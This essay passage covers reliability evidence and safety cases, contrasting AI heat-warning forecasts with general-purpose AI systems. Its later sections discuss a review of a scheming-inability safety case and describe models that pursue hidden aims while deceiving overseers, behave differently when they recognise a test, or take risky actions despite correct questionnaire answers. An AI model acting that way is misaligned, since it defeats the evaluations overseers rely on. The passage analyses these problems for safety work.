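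A heat-warning service that accepts a 5% miss rate has a much easier target than the car, but it needs the same kind of prior evidence. A warmer climate changes its operating conditions, as a new city changes the car's. High initial confidence in the car might come from a simple emergency braking system that engineers can verify. The service's AI ensemble has no comparable part. If confidence in the service comes from the belief that new heatwaves resemble old ones, the calculation only expresses that unverified claim as a number.

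The standard calculation also treats failures as independent, but forecast errors on hot days tend to come in runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this by using a separate probability of failure for a test that immediately follows a failed one.

### Reliable for what purpose?

Philosophers have debated whether a good record can justify trust in a system that nobody fully understands. In *Grounds for Trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) defend computational reliabilism, the view that people may believe the results of a computer simulation if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can follow every step. The grounds for calling a process reliable include verification and validation, tests of whether results survive changes in assumptions, the method's past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

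Koskinen's objection that software can't take responsibility applies here too, although a weather service can take responsibility for its warnings. The generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised in 1998 as a general objection to reliabilism, is more serious for a safety case. Any single forecast belongs to many types of process. Suppose an ensemble is right about dangerous heat on 98% of all summer days but on only 70% of days that turn out to be dangerous. Whether a forecast counts as coming from a reliable process depends on which group we judge it by, and reliabilism doesn't by itself settle which group to use.

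In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), Wendy Parker argues that people should evaluate a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, which depends on its users and circumstances as well as on how well it represents the world. Assessors applying this standard might find AIFS ENS adequate for heat warnings but not for windstorm warnings.

Parker's view fits the evidence better than a general verdict on whether AI forecasts are reliable, but it doesn't remove the need for extrapolation. If the purpose is to warn of heat more extreme than any in the archive, the service is asking the right question but still lacks the scores to answer it.

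### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI systems, such as large language models, also write safety cases, sometimes to argue that a system is unable to do something dangerous. Google DeepMind made such a case about scheming, or pursuing hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers developed three counter-cases against important parts of the argument.

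In one counter-case, reviewers disputed that test results can show that a model lacks basic situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test) and stealth at the level of the best humans. The tests recorded behaviour on particular tasks, but the claim was about abilities inside the model. The reviewers also found it unclear which system the safety case covered, because a model in use may have tools and accumulated context. They concluded that behavioural tests of a black-box model can't justify a high-stakes deployment on their own.

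The arithmetic of rare failures supports the reviewers, and claims that a model can't do something are even harder to test. A low score is evidence for such a claim only if the test brought out the model's best performance. A language model might perform differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a problem with no counterpart in weather models.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) objects to using questionnaire answers, which are even further from real use, as evidence that agents are safe. Agents are systems that take actions, such as running programs or sending messages. An agent could answer a question about a risky action correctly and still take that action when it has the tools. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* draws on methods from established safety engineering for a case study of two dangers: a model that only appears to share its developers'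 aims, and one that could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

Much of the heat-warning case also applies to these systems. Developers still have to test the version they release, count different kinds of failure separately, and check whether a second model makes the same mistakes as the first. Using one language model to check another is a weak fallback if both learned from similar text.

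The main difference from a weather model is that nobody can list the kinds of case a general-purpose system will face. A weather model receives the same variables on the same grid every time, and its developers can score it on decades of global weather. People can give a general-purpose system almost any text, and they keep finding new tasks for it. Without an agreed list of kinds of case, nobody can reweight a test score to match real use or say whether the tests miss 5% or 50% of that use, so even the uncertainty in the overall failure rate is unknown.

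Some users also look for inputs that defeat a system's safeguards, just as a search for new alloys finds the ones a model overrates. Heatwaves, by contrast, occur regardless of where a forecasting model is weak.

Developers can make the problem much easier by narrowing the use. Suppose a hospital uses a language model only to copy drug doses from typed letters into a database. The hospital can score the model on a random sample of letters, count missing and wrong doses separately, refuse handwritten letters and have a pharmacist check each dose before anyone gives the drug. Its safety case would look much like the one for heat warnings, with the advantage that the pharmacist checks every output in time.

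When an agent works for any user on any task, people can't check everything it does before it takes effect. They can test code it writes before they install it, and a proof-checking program can verify a formal mathematical proof. But if the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, a check can find the mistake only afterward, just as a check on a forecast can find a missed heatwave only after the heat arrives.
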